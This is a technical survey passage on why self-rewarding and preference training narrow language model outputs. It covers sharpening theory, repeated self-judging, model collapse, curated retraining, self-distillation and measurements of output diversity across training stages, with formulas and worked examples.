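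A model may need training to give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, chooses A and misses the most likely answer. Finding the most likely answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, although calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. This difference is the generation–verification gap within a single model. Once an answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it.

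Huang and colleagues analyse two kinds of algorithm. The first draws N answers per prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. The second maximises the self-reward under a KL penalty. They implement it with a variant of DPO that draws two answers per prompt and fits the difference in their rewards instead of only recording which is higher.

Both depend on coverage, here the average number of samples needed to draw the top answer once:

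$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the top answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws and scores samples needs a number of samples proportional to κ₀/ε² to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. The imitation method matches this bound. The DPO variant needs a stronger form of coverage and a clear margin between the top answer and the next. If two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal too, so the learner needs very precise estimates to separate them.

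Exploration can reduce the need for coverage. Huang and colleagues add a bonus for trying new answers, as Xie and colleagues did for online DPO. In the simplified model with weights on fixed features, the number of samples then grows only polynomially with the number of features, while κ₀ can grow exponentially. The learner needs fewer samples because what it finds out about one answer partly applies to others with similar features. But with this reward, exploration only speeds up the search for the answer to which the starting model gives the highest probability. The learner still has no reason to prefer a better answer to which that model gives a low probability.

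Sharpening therefore helps only if the model's probable answers are good ones. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from several models and kept the most probable. This method beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task in their main experiments, and beat greedy decoding on every dataset for at least one model. Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning.

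They then trained two models to imitate their own most probable answers. Compared with the untrained model's greedy answers, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on the MATH benchmark, but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are for the best checkpoint, on tasks chosen because sharpening had already looked promising there. The models also had little need to find anything new, since 50 samples almost always included a correct answer across the models and tasks. Some of the tasks, though, were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, on which 50 guesses would often include a correct answer.

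### When confidence is the reward, the odds are squared

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens if a developer repeats sharpening. Suppose the model before round t + 1 is π_t, its own log-probability is the reward, and the reference resets each round. Then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

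With β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This also squares the odds between any two answers. If the model starts out giving two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the odds between them rise from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6 to 1 after one, two and three rounds.

| Rounds completed | Judge updated each round | Judge frozen at the start | Chance that two samples differ, updated judge |
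|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 48% |
| 1 | 69/31 | 69/31 | 43% |
| 2 | 84/16 | 77/23 | 28% |
| 3 | 96/4 | 84/16 | 7% |

The second answer almost disappears, although nothing is wrong with it. An outside judge that scored the two equally would leave the ideal policy at 60/40, though real training can narrow outputs under an outside judge too, as the next section describes. A frozen self-judge also moves the policy toward the first answer, but more slowly, because its confidence does not grow with the policy's. A smaller β speeds up the shift. At β = 0.1, one round raises the odds to the 11th power and moves the split from 60/40 to about 99/1.

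The second answer still falls from 40% to 4% even if it is better, because the reward measures only which answer is more common. Exact updates never change the order of the answers, so the most common answer at the start is still the most common after many rounds.

A common answer can also lose if its probability is split among many wordings. Suppose a correct answer has 100 equally likely wordings that add up to 60%, and a wrong answer has one wording with a probability of 40%. Squaring gives 100 × 0.006², or 0.0036, for the correct answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so after one round the model is correct only 2% of the time. If the reward were the log of the total probability of each final answer, the correct one would rise to 69%. In tests by Huang and colleagues, majority voting, which also groups responses by final answer, generally improved accuracy more than choosing the single most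 probable response.

### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

DPO also needs a difference between the two answers, and as the model concentrates on one, its samples differ less and less often (last column of the table). *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related change in actual self-rewarding training. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank about ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

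The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. As that distance approaches zero, so does the update. They call this a collapse of training, but their own runs look more like slowing progress. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 11.0% after the first to 19.7% after the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, the score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and then slipped to 8.8.

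Their remedy takes the two answers from models at different stages of training:

- For the rejected answer, the current model scores its own samples and samples from the initial model, and the method takes the lowest-scoring one.
- DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
- If the future model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the new pairs.

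Since each round trains two models, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding, best of four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% | 9.4 |
| Past model only, best of four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4 |
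| Past and future models, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having the past model write the rejected answers. Because that model never improved, its answers stayed worse than the chosen ones, which restored the contrast between them. Using the past model also makes the data partly off-policy. The advantage was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, which had a win rate of 33.7%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary self-rewarding.

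Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model. The six-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones.

### What the 2026 guarantees cover

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze repeated self-judging theoretically and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They study the same process as the squared-odds example, with the current model's log-probability as the reward and the reference reset each round. They first show that a single round can fail. In the worst case, the new model gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that is at least about √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where n is the number of pairs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

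For T rounds with n pairs each, they prove an upper bound that holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{n^{1/2}\,\gamma\,\delta}, \qquad q = \big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-1/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is not yet nearly certain of its top answer. The second term in the numerator contains κ₀, the coverage of the starting model, and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because q is below one. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

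The guarantee assumes that the class of models contains the best policy for the objective and that each round minimises its loss exactly. It also requires two constants, γ and c, to be above zero for every prompt and every round, including the start. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer.

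The definition of c undermines the main conclusion. Since c also covers the starting model, neither 1/π₀(y\*) nor its average, κ₀, can exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after a single round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. For a poor starting model, the first term is also very large. If the top answer to even one prompt has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, c is at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is then uninformative unless each round has more than a billion pairs, even before dividing by γ and δ.

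The theorem is also only about concentration, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer satisfies it as well as one that becomes certain of a right one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model more consistent with itself rather than fitting it to an external preference. They count a probability close to one on a single answer as success, but in that state two samples rarely differ, and DPO has almost nothing left to compare.

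## Why outputs narrow, and at which stage of training

A self-judging model's outputs narrow because it rewards answers it is already confident in. Outputs can also narrow when an outside judge ranks them, and even when nobody does. A model retrained on a finite set of its own samples loses some rare answers by chance. A judge that chooses which samples to keep removes more answers, including some good ones.

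### Losing rare answers by chance

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied generations of models, each trained on the unselected output of the one before. They call the result *model collapse*. Early on, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to that data.

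Suppose each new model exactly matches the answer frequencies in a finite set of samples from the previous model. A set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand answer, by the same calculation as for pass@k. Once an answer is missed, every later model gives it a probability of zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process eventually leaves a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original probability.

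Variety among common answers lasts much longer. With M samples per generation, the chance that two samples differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each generation, so with 1,000 samples it takes about 690 generations to halve. Real networks add errors because they cannot represent every distribution and training does not fit the data perfectly.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34 for the model trained on real text and 20 to 28 points higher for later generations trained only on generated text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these runs also lasted twice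 as many epochs. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so chance was not the only cause of the losses.

### What keeping the original data changes

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that, in linear models, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last one, but stays below a fixed limit if the datasets accumulate.

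Estimating an average shows why. Suppose each generation produces n new data points, and the average of n points has an error with variance v. With replacement, every generation adds a fresh error to the last estimate, so after k generations the variance is kv. With accumulation, the new points make up only 1/k of the data in generation k. Their error moves the estimate by only 1/k as much and adds v/k² to the variance. The total is

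$$v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k^2}\right) \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \;\approx\; 1.645\,v$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10v if each generation's data replaces the earlier data and 1.55v if the data accumulates. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives the same upper limit, a factor of 1.645, for excess error in linear regression over any number of generations.

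*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. But the two papers define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of real data, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only error that grows without limit. An error 1.645 times as large is a collapse only by the first definition. *Position* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls towards zero. A fixed share of real data is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary.

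### How selection removes variety

Preference training copies its samples selectively. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining on samples that people have selected. Its example is image generators that offer four pictures per request. The user keeps one, and the kept pictures end up in later training sets.

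In each round of their process, the model p_t produces K candidates. A judge picks one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to K. If the next model fits the winners exactly, its probabilities are

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_{K-1})}}\right]$$

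where the average is over the K − 1 rival candidates. The factor after p_t(y) is K times the answer's average chance of winning. It is always below K, so a choice between two candidates can at most double an answer's probability in one round. With very many candidates, the factor approaches e^{r(y)} divided by its average. In that limit, t rounds of selection give the same result as a single round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t.

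To see why variety falls, take K = 2 and write a and b for the two candidates' values of e^r. The winner's expected value is (a² + b²)/(a + b). This exceeds the plain average of a and b by

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a+b} - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}$$

Selection therefore gains nothing when the candidates are equally good, and more the further apart they are. If r\* is the highest reward any answer can get, a + b is at most 2e^{r\*}. The average of (a − b)² is twice the variance, which gives the K = 2 case of Ferbach and colleagues' general result:

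$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r^*}}$$

The average can never exceed e^{r\*}, so the gains have to shrink to zero, and the variance has to shrink with them.

The variance here is the variance of the reward, so several answers can survive, but only if they have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model sometimes gives answers with the highest reward, the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to those answers. Suppose answers A and B both have a reward of 1.0 and start at 50% and 30%, while C has a reward of 0.9 and starts at 20%. With many candidates per choice, C falls to 8% after ten rounds and 0.2% after 50, although it is nearly as good as the others. A and B approach 62.5% and 37.5%, keeping their original ratio of five to three.

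Adding original data to every round prevents this. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, no answer can fall below half its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started.

### Several preferences, and preferences that change

That theorem assumes a single fixed reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead let two groups with different tastes do the selecting. Each choice uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

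$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}\right]$$

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^{r₁} and e^{r₂} under the current model. If the first group's favourites become rare, Z₁ falls, and each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. In the extreme case, the first group picks only its own favourites, which then make up a share q of the winners however rare they were before.

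The protection weakens if the groups partly like each other's favourites. Falahati and colleagues call this overlap leakage and measure it with two numbers, κ₁ and κ₂, which are zero when there is none. If the first group makes a fraction q of the choices, its favourites keep a long-run share between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂). If both leakages are 0.1 and the groups choose equally often, that share is between 44% and 56%. If the first group makes only 5% of the choices with the same leakage, the lower limit is zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees that its favourites survive.

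The proof assumes that the two sets of favourites do not overlap and that all other answers lose probability in every round. A developer would also have to keep the two preferences separate, because a reward model fitted to both groups' pooled rankings gives each answer one score, and the single-reward theorem applies again. Even with separate preferences, the answers can narrow within each group's favourites.

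*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. If the model trains only on selected samples, an answer with a large enough head start takes over completely, and the users come to prefer it. Any answer with distinctive features can take over, so the outcome depends on the starting point. But if each round contains enough reference data, the model and the users settle into the same equilibrium from every starting point.

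Guaranteeing convergence can require nearly all of the data to be reference data. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, one round of selection magnifies the difference between two models by at most 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}), where τ measures how sharply users discriminate. At τ = 1 this is about 139, so the bound guarantees convergence only if selected samples make up less than about 0.7% of the data. Even for users who barely discriminate, the limit is about 17%. These are worst-case figures, and convergence may need far less reference data in practice. Training may also converge to a single equilibrium without varied outputs, because their variety depends on the reference data the developer chooses.

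### What the ideal update does to equally good answers

Ferbach and colleagues' result that A and B keep their ratio also holds for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. As shown earlier, the log-ratio of two answers changes by the difference in their rewards divided by β, so two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that perfectly optimizing the usual objective still produces narrow outputs. At β = 0.001, a common setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the answer that started out more likely remains more likely at every value of β.

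GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the threshold, described earlier, at which a rare but better answer overtakes a common one. In one simulation, the better answer had a reward of 1.0 and the common one 0.75, but the better answer started out 6.7 times rarer. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

The argument is strongest for reward models, which rarely give two good essays exactly the same score. A correctness check gives every correct answer the same score, so the ideal update does not make the correct answers less varied. Suppose a model gives a common correct solution, X, 9% of the time, a rare correct solution, Y, 1% of the time, and a wrong answer 90% of the time. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy gives X 90% of the time and Y 10%. X is still nine times as likely as Y, and both are ten times as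 likely as before.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues instead attribute lost variety to the KL divergence that RL implicitly minimises between the policy and its target. RL minimises it in the direction that lets a policy leave out parts of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters only when a model is too inflexible to match the target, since a flexible model trained to convergence matches it in either case. Few real runs converge, so both explanations may apply.

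### Why real training does not keep the ratio

Real training departs from the ideal partly because it rewards only the solutions it has sampled. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this *selection bias* in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. Among correct solutions, the more common ones are more likely to be sampled and so to gain probability. In 16 samples, X appears at least once 78% of the time, but Y only 15%. If X appears and Y does not, the update treats Y like a wrong answer.

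The gradient adds a bias of its own, even when the rewards are exact. If a model has an adjustable score for each whole answer and trains on average reward alone, the gradient for answer i is

$$\frac{\partial\,\bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where p_i is the answer's probability, z_i its score, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. X and Y have the same reward, but X is nine times as common, so its score rises nine times as fast. Calculating the result of each kind of update gives:

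| | X (common, correct) | Y (rare, correct) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Ideal update, β = 0.2 | 84.9% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Same update, but only X was sampled | 93.6% | 0.07% | 6.3% |
| Small gradient steps without a penalty, until 99% are correct | 98.6% | 0.4% | 1% |

In the last two rows, training makes Y less likely even though Y is correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the average-reward objective, which a KL penalty only opposes.

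Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*, in which a correct solution's gain is proportional to its starting probability. In the ideal update, X gains 76 percentage points and Y gains eight, which keeps their ratio at nine to one and so does not narrow the range of correct solutions any further. The narrowing comes from selection bias, and it compounds over repeated rounds because a solution that has become rarer is less likely to appear in the next batch.

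In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) find that the training method affects how probability is divided among equally correct solutions. They model training as a smooth flow that rescales probabilities directly, without the extra factor p_i above. In this model, GRPO preserves the ratio between the probabilities of correct solutions on average, but nothing restores the ratio when random sampling disturbs it, so one solution can take over by chance, much as in model collapse. STaR, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, favours whichever correct solution is most probable until it has displaced the others.

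For DPO, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict the opposite, that correct solutions become equally likely. This seems to conflict with the ideal DPO policy, which keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of solutions with equal rewards. Their formula depends on each solution's probability, whereas the DPO loss depends on how far that probability has moved from its value under the reference model. In practice, the squeezing effect described earlier can also make DPO shift probability towards the answers that are already most likely.

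### Self-distillation favours answers that are already common

Self-distillation is a newer method in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The student writes an answer. The teacher, usually a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the same question and a correct solution, then assigns a probability to each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

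Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that this method can widen the gap between two correct answers even at its ideal solution. They add a KL penalty with weight β and derive the best policy:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, d) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

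Here π₀ is the starting model and d is the correct solution, or demonstration, shown to the teacher. The score s(y) takes the place of a reward. It measures how much a demonstration increases the log-probability of the answer y, averaged over demonstrations.

If the demonstrations come from the model's own correct answers, nine in ten will be X and one in ten will be Y. Suppose that a demonstration of X raises the teacher's probability of X from 9% to 60% and leaves Y at 1%, while a demonstration of Y raises Y to 60% and leaves X at 9%. The average log-increase is 0.9 × log(60/9) = 1.71 for X and 0.1 × log(60/1) = 0.41 for Y. Without a KL penalty, the ratio of X to Y rises from 9 to about 33. This happens because the student gets feedback from X demonstrations nine times as often, even though the teacher raises either solution to the same 60% when it is demonstrated.

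Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model that had to find paths through graphs. Several paths of varying length led to a target, each through a different kind of node, such as birds or fruits. After self-distillation, the model did well with a single attempt, and on larger graphs it outperformed the models trained with GRPO. But extra attempts hardly helped, and its 64 attempts per graph used the fewest kinds of path. Self-distillation failed completely on graphs with edges missing from the routes to one of the two targets. GRPO also produced fairly low variety until the researchers added a reward for variety.

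On four sets of multiple-choice science questions, self-distillation was again more accurate than GRPO with one attempt but gained less from 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence that the model lost solution methods, because a model can raise its pass@k on multiple-choice questions by guessing differently each time.

### Measurements at each stage of training

To find out where variety disappears in practice, Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared 13 models with seven billion parameters, all from the same pretrained base:

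- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and RL with verifiable rewards.
- **Instruct** started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, learned from a broader set of examples without reasoning, and then also went through DPO and RL.
- **RL-Zero**, with six versions, went straight from the base model to RL.

Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The main measure of variety is the average distance between vectors that represent the meanings of the 16 answers. A second measure converts these distances into an effective number of different answers. A third counts distinct word sequences, and a fourth tests whether answers contradict one another. For the Think models, all four measures cover only the final answer, not the reasoning before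 it.

The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues report that Instruct's sharpest drop came in DPO. This is consistent with the larger loss in Instruct's first column because Instruct began from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning on broader examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. The rise during fine-tuning shows that a narrowed model can regain variety from more varied data.

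DPO did not always reduce variety. The average distance between answers rose in four cases:

| Models and task | Base model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, algebra problems | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Think, geometry problems | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Think, short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Instruct, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 |

The three increases for Think are tiny. The increase for Instruct is substantial, but RL then cut the figure to 0.078. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that fine-tuning has made too narrow. They also think DPO removed little diversity from Think because its chosen and rejected answers were already alike. However, much of the Olmo 3 preference data came from other models, so these figures are not a direct test of self-generated preference data.

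The RL stages did use the model's own samples, and on average they had little effect on the variety of its outputs. RL-Zero is weak evidence that RL barely narrows a model, because it may have kept its variety only because it had changed so little. It barely improved on school mathematics, where the base model solved 56% of the problems with one attempt and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

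The outputs lost variety in meaning rather than wording. For stories, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based only on wording would have shown an increase in variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, but their detailed results are less uniform. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. Quality also fell sharply, so some of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

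### When narrowing is harmful

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because there are usually many more wrong answers than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of variety caused by removing errors from the rest by measuring variety again among correct answers only. In that measurement, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks.

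Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. On one set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by seven. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). A later section covers cases where training lowers pass@k below the starting model's.

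Whether more variety helps depends on the task. When Gai and colleagues added a reward bonus for less likely solutions, performance improved on Countdown, a number puzzle that often has many solutions, but fell on a set of mathematics problems with fewer. Penalizing unlikely solutions had the opposite effect on both.

Questions without a single right answer offer no such check on what has been lost. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred the later models' stories more than 97% of the time. This training therefore helps someone who wants one good story but may hurt someone who wants a range of ideas. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, the final Think model's responses had 78% less variety than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues note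 that their measures do not show which viewpoints disappeared.

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied repetition on a much larger scale. They had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral 3 family began 17% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the collection had only 1,442 poems and few rhymes have the chance to repeat in such a small sample.

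The models could still produce many other rhymes. Each used about 9,800 to 20,100 different rhyming pairs across its roughly 70,000 poems, but most of those pairs were rare. Most of the rare pairs are therefore outside the model's effective support when someone requests only ten poems, even though they are within it at 70,000. All 16 models had already been through post-training, so the study does not show how much of the repetition began at that stage.

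## Own samples against other models' samples in preference training

A model's own samples may contain few good answers, and training on them can make its answers less varied. Ranking answers from other models might avoid both problems, but the model's own samples worked better in early comparisons. In later experiments, the better source depended on the starting model, the task and the quality of the other models' answers.

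### The case for own samples in 2024

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested two features of preference training: drawing fresh answers from the current policy, and lowering the probability of bad answers, as DPO does with rejected answers.

The simplest test was a bandit problem in which an answer is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of a known reward for each token. The best tokens were ones the starting policy rarely picked in one version, and roughly the ones it picked most in another. Each policy learned to imitate the best of several samples, and the total number of samples was the same in every run. Drawing small batches often, from the latest policy, worked better than drawing large batches rarely, but the advantage was much smaller when the best tokens were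 already common.

The same pattern appeared in language models when the reward depended on an answer's length. Fresh samples helped when shorter was always better, which made the best answers very unlikely at first, but they worked only about as well as stale samples when the best length was the average length in the data. Making bad answers less likely also helped only in the first case, where DPO on a fixed dataset clearly beat imitating the chosen answers. DPO on fresh samples, which combines both methods, did best.

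Tajwar and colleagues then tested models on ordinary requests. Fresher samples led to higher rewards for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model under two training algorithms. For a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO on a fixed dataset raised the reward more than imitation did.

In both artificial tests, as in the earlier 20-feature example, the reward rises gradually. A sequence scores higher with one more good token, and an answer scores higher if it is a few words shorter. The tests therefore do not show that fresh sampling can turn up a rare answer when only that answer earns any reward.

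Tang and colleagues (2024) also compared online and offline training in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. Li and Khashabi (2025) report in *SIMPLEMIX* that Tang and colleagues concluded on-policy data works better, and add that the gap was smallest on general chat requests.

### Why training on own samples is fast but favours common answers

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results in terms of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the current policy, p, and the best policy, q. Imitating a fixed set of good answers minimises the forward divergence, KL(q‖p), which is large if p misses any answer that q often gives. They call this *mode-covering*. RL on the policy's own samples minimises the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), with an added penalty. This is *mode-seeking*, so the policy quickly concentrates on some of the good answers.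 DPO on a fixed dataset does not minimise the reverse divergence, but it has a similar result because pushing down rejected answers causes the squeezing effect described earlier.

If each answer has its own adjustable score, z(y), one gradient step of size η changes the scores by

$$\text{forward: } \Delta z(y) = \eta\,\big[q(y) - p(y)\big]$$

$$\text{reverse: } \Delta z(y) = \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

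The reverse step contains the factor p(y), which makes updates to rare answers smaller, as in the gradient of the average reward. Suppose A and B are both correct and should become equally likely, but A starts four times as likely as B. The table shows the result of one step of size 1.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Target | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
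| After a forward step | 35.5% | 10.3% | 54.2% |
| After a reverse step | 38.6% | 7.6% | 53.7% |

The forward and reverse steps remove about the same share of wrong answers, but the forward step lowers the ratio of A to B from 4 to 3.4, while the reverse step raises it to 5.1. The direction would stop mattering at convergence, but few real runs converge.

### Crossing both kinds of data over two rounds

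Sun and colleagues tested whether on-policy data is better for every starting model. They ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of the model's own answers and other models' answers. The latter came from UltraFeedback, which collects answers from many models. PairRM ranked all the pairs.

Of the three main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only been trained to imitate example conversations. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

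| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Others' answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Others', then others' | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Others', then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then others' | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.5% |

Llama gained more from its own answers every time. Zephyr at first gained more from other models' answers, but after it had trained on those, its own answers added 12.5 points, while another round of other models' answers added only 3.0. Phi-2 got worse after one round on its own answers, and a second round still left it slightly below its starting score. Its scores differ by only a point or two on 805 test prompts, so this is weaker evidence than the results for the larger models.

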